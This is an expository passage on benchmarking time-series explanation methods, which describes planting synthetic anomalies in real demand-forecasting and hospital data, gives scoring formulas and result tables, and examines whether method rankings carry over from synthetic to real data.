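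Test designers can get both a known answer and a realistic background by planting a pattern in real data. Kamarthi, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for demand forecasts in *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations*. Their series form a hierarchy in which, for example, sales of individual products add up to sales of a product group. The four datasets cover sales at the chemical company Dow, sales at Walmart (the M5 dataset), Australian tourism and visits to Wikipedia articles.

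Their procedure was:

1. Generate Gaussian noise with an anomaly in it. The anomaly is one cycle of a sine wave, a set of fast waves whose average rises or falls, or a stretch with a tenth of the usual variance.
2. Assign the anomaly to one series, to several series with the same parent, or to series at different levels of the hierarchy. It can also go into external variables, such as economic indicators.
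3. Add the result to the real data.
4. Compute the explanation before and after the addition, and score the change.

Scoring the change matters because the real series already contain informative patterns that nobody has marked. This way, an explanation isn't penalised for highlighting a real peak in sales both before and after the addition.

The main score compares the importance of the planted step with the average importance in its series:

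score = (importance at planted step − average over steps) / (highest importance − lowest importance)

If five steps have importances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the pattern is at the third step, the score is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.5, or 0.8. As printed, though, the formula averages over the steps of one series but takes the highest and lowest values over all series at one step, so the score's scale also depends on the other series.

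Kamarthi and colleagues tested four explanation methods on four forecasters. For large hierarchies, they also proposed multiplying the importances along the path between two series instead of computing every pair directly. This shortcut reduced the running time on the full Dow hierarchy from 6,115 seconds to 124. The table gives the scores with the shortcut, for patterns that could be in any variable.

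| | Dow: sine cycle | Dow: moving waves | Dow: low variance | M5: sine cycle | M5: moving waves | M5: low variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

SmoothGrad was the best method for all three patterns on M5 but the worst for two of them on Dow. Both tests used the same kinds of pattern, forecasters and explanation methods, so the difference must come from the real data and what the forecasters learned from them. A benchmark with only one artificial background would not have shown this difference.

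The real background also changes how hard a pattern is to detect. Suppose the generated noise and the real series both have variance 1 and no dependence between steps. In the low-variance stretch, the generated noise falls to variance 0.1 but the real series stays at 1, so the total falls only from 2 to 1.1. By the formula for changes in variance, each step then gives 0.07 nats of information, instead of 0.70 without the real series. A detector that raises a false alarm once every 1,000 steps would need about 93 steps to detect the change, up from about 10, and Dow's monthly data cover only 66 steps.

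Taking the difference between two explanations works perfectly only for simple models. If the forecaster is a weighted sum, integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives each input a change equal to its weight times the added value, which is exactly the pattern's contribution. The plain gradient is the same before and after, so its change is zero everywhere even though it describes the model correctly. A more complex forecaster might respond to a rise only when sales are already high. Adding the rise would then make the earlier sales important too, but the mask would mark them as irrelevant. Kamarthi and colleagues train their forecasters on the altered data but do not make clear whether the "before" explanation is for the same trained network. If it isn't, the change also includes differences between the two networks.

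The planted pattern is still clean, additive and sharp at its edges, and the rest of the data don't change with it. If a designer added a rise in creatinine to a real patient's record, the urine output and the doctors' orders would stay the same. A network that had learned how these channels move together might well ignore the rise.

*CasualSynth* (2026) describes data that could help test interpretability methods. It used three algorithms to look for causal links between 20 variables from 50,000 intensive-care stays. It kept the links that at least two algorithms found, and two intensive-care specialists removed the implausible ones, leaving 31. A change in one variable could then spread to others along these links. But the benchmark was built to evaluate data generators, and the links connect variables, not time steps, so there is no onset to check an explanation against.

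Real changes can also remove a pattern from the data. Dow lost a major customer in early 2020, and large periodic peaks disappeared from one group of series. Kamarthi and colleagues check their explanations of such cases against the accounts of Dow's experts, which may be wrong about timing. For example, the experts attribute a rise in demand for household products after the 22nd month to people staying at home during the pandemic. The data begin in January 2018, so the 22nd month is October 2019, several months before the lockdowns.

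### Whether rankings carry over

Benchmarks usually score explanations differently on synthetic and real data. *Beyond Sufficiency*, for example, uses planted masks on three synthetic datasets and an occlusion test on three real ones. Readers can compare how the methods rank on the two kinds of data, but they can't compare the scores directly.

The FIT experiments allow the same comparison. The first column below shows how well each explanation matched the onset mask on State. The other columns show how much the network's AUROC fell when the 50 highest-ranked observations were removed.

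| | State: AUROC against the mask | Mortality: fall in AUROC | Interventions: fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.798 | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.565 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Occlusion, values drawn from the data | 0.554 | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.550 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Occlusion, uniform random values | 0.538 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.486 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| LIME | 0.482 | 0.087 | 0.064 |

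FIT ranked first on State and on mortality but second to last on interventions. Gradient SHAP ranked first on interventions despite scoring below chance on State. The rank correlation is 0.07 between State and mortality, −0.36 between State and interventions, and −0.75 between the two hospital tasks. With only seven methods, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, and many of the differences on interventions are within the reported error. But if rankings differ between two tasks on the same patients, the artificial data can't be the only reason they differ between State and the hospital tasks.

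Rankings held up better in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, where every method explained the same type of forecaster. The methods ranked in the same order on two of the three real datasets as on the planted events (the forecaster's own gates, occlusion, integrated gradients, Dynamask). On the third, weather data, integrated gradients ranked above occlusion. The two datasets with matching rankings are recordings of the same electrical transformer at different intervals, so they count as little more than one confirmation. The real-data test also favors the gates, because it removes inputs in the way the forecaster was designed to handle.

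KernelSHAP scored low on both synthetic and public data, which suggests that poor methods may be easier to identify than good ones. But low rankings don't always carry over from one kind of data to another. Of the methods Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared, LIME was second best on bird outlines, but on tabular data it had the worst results on both measures.
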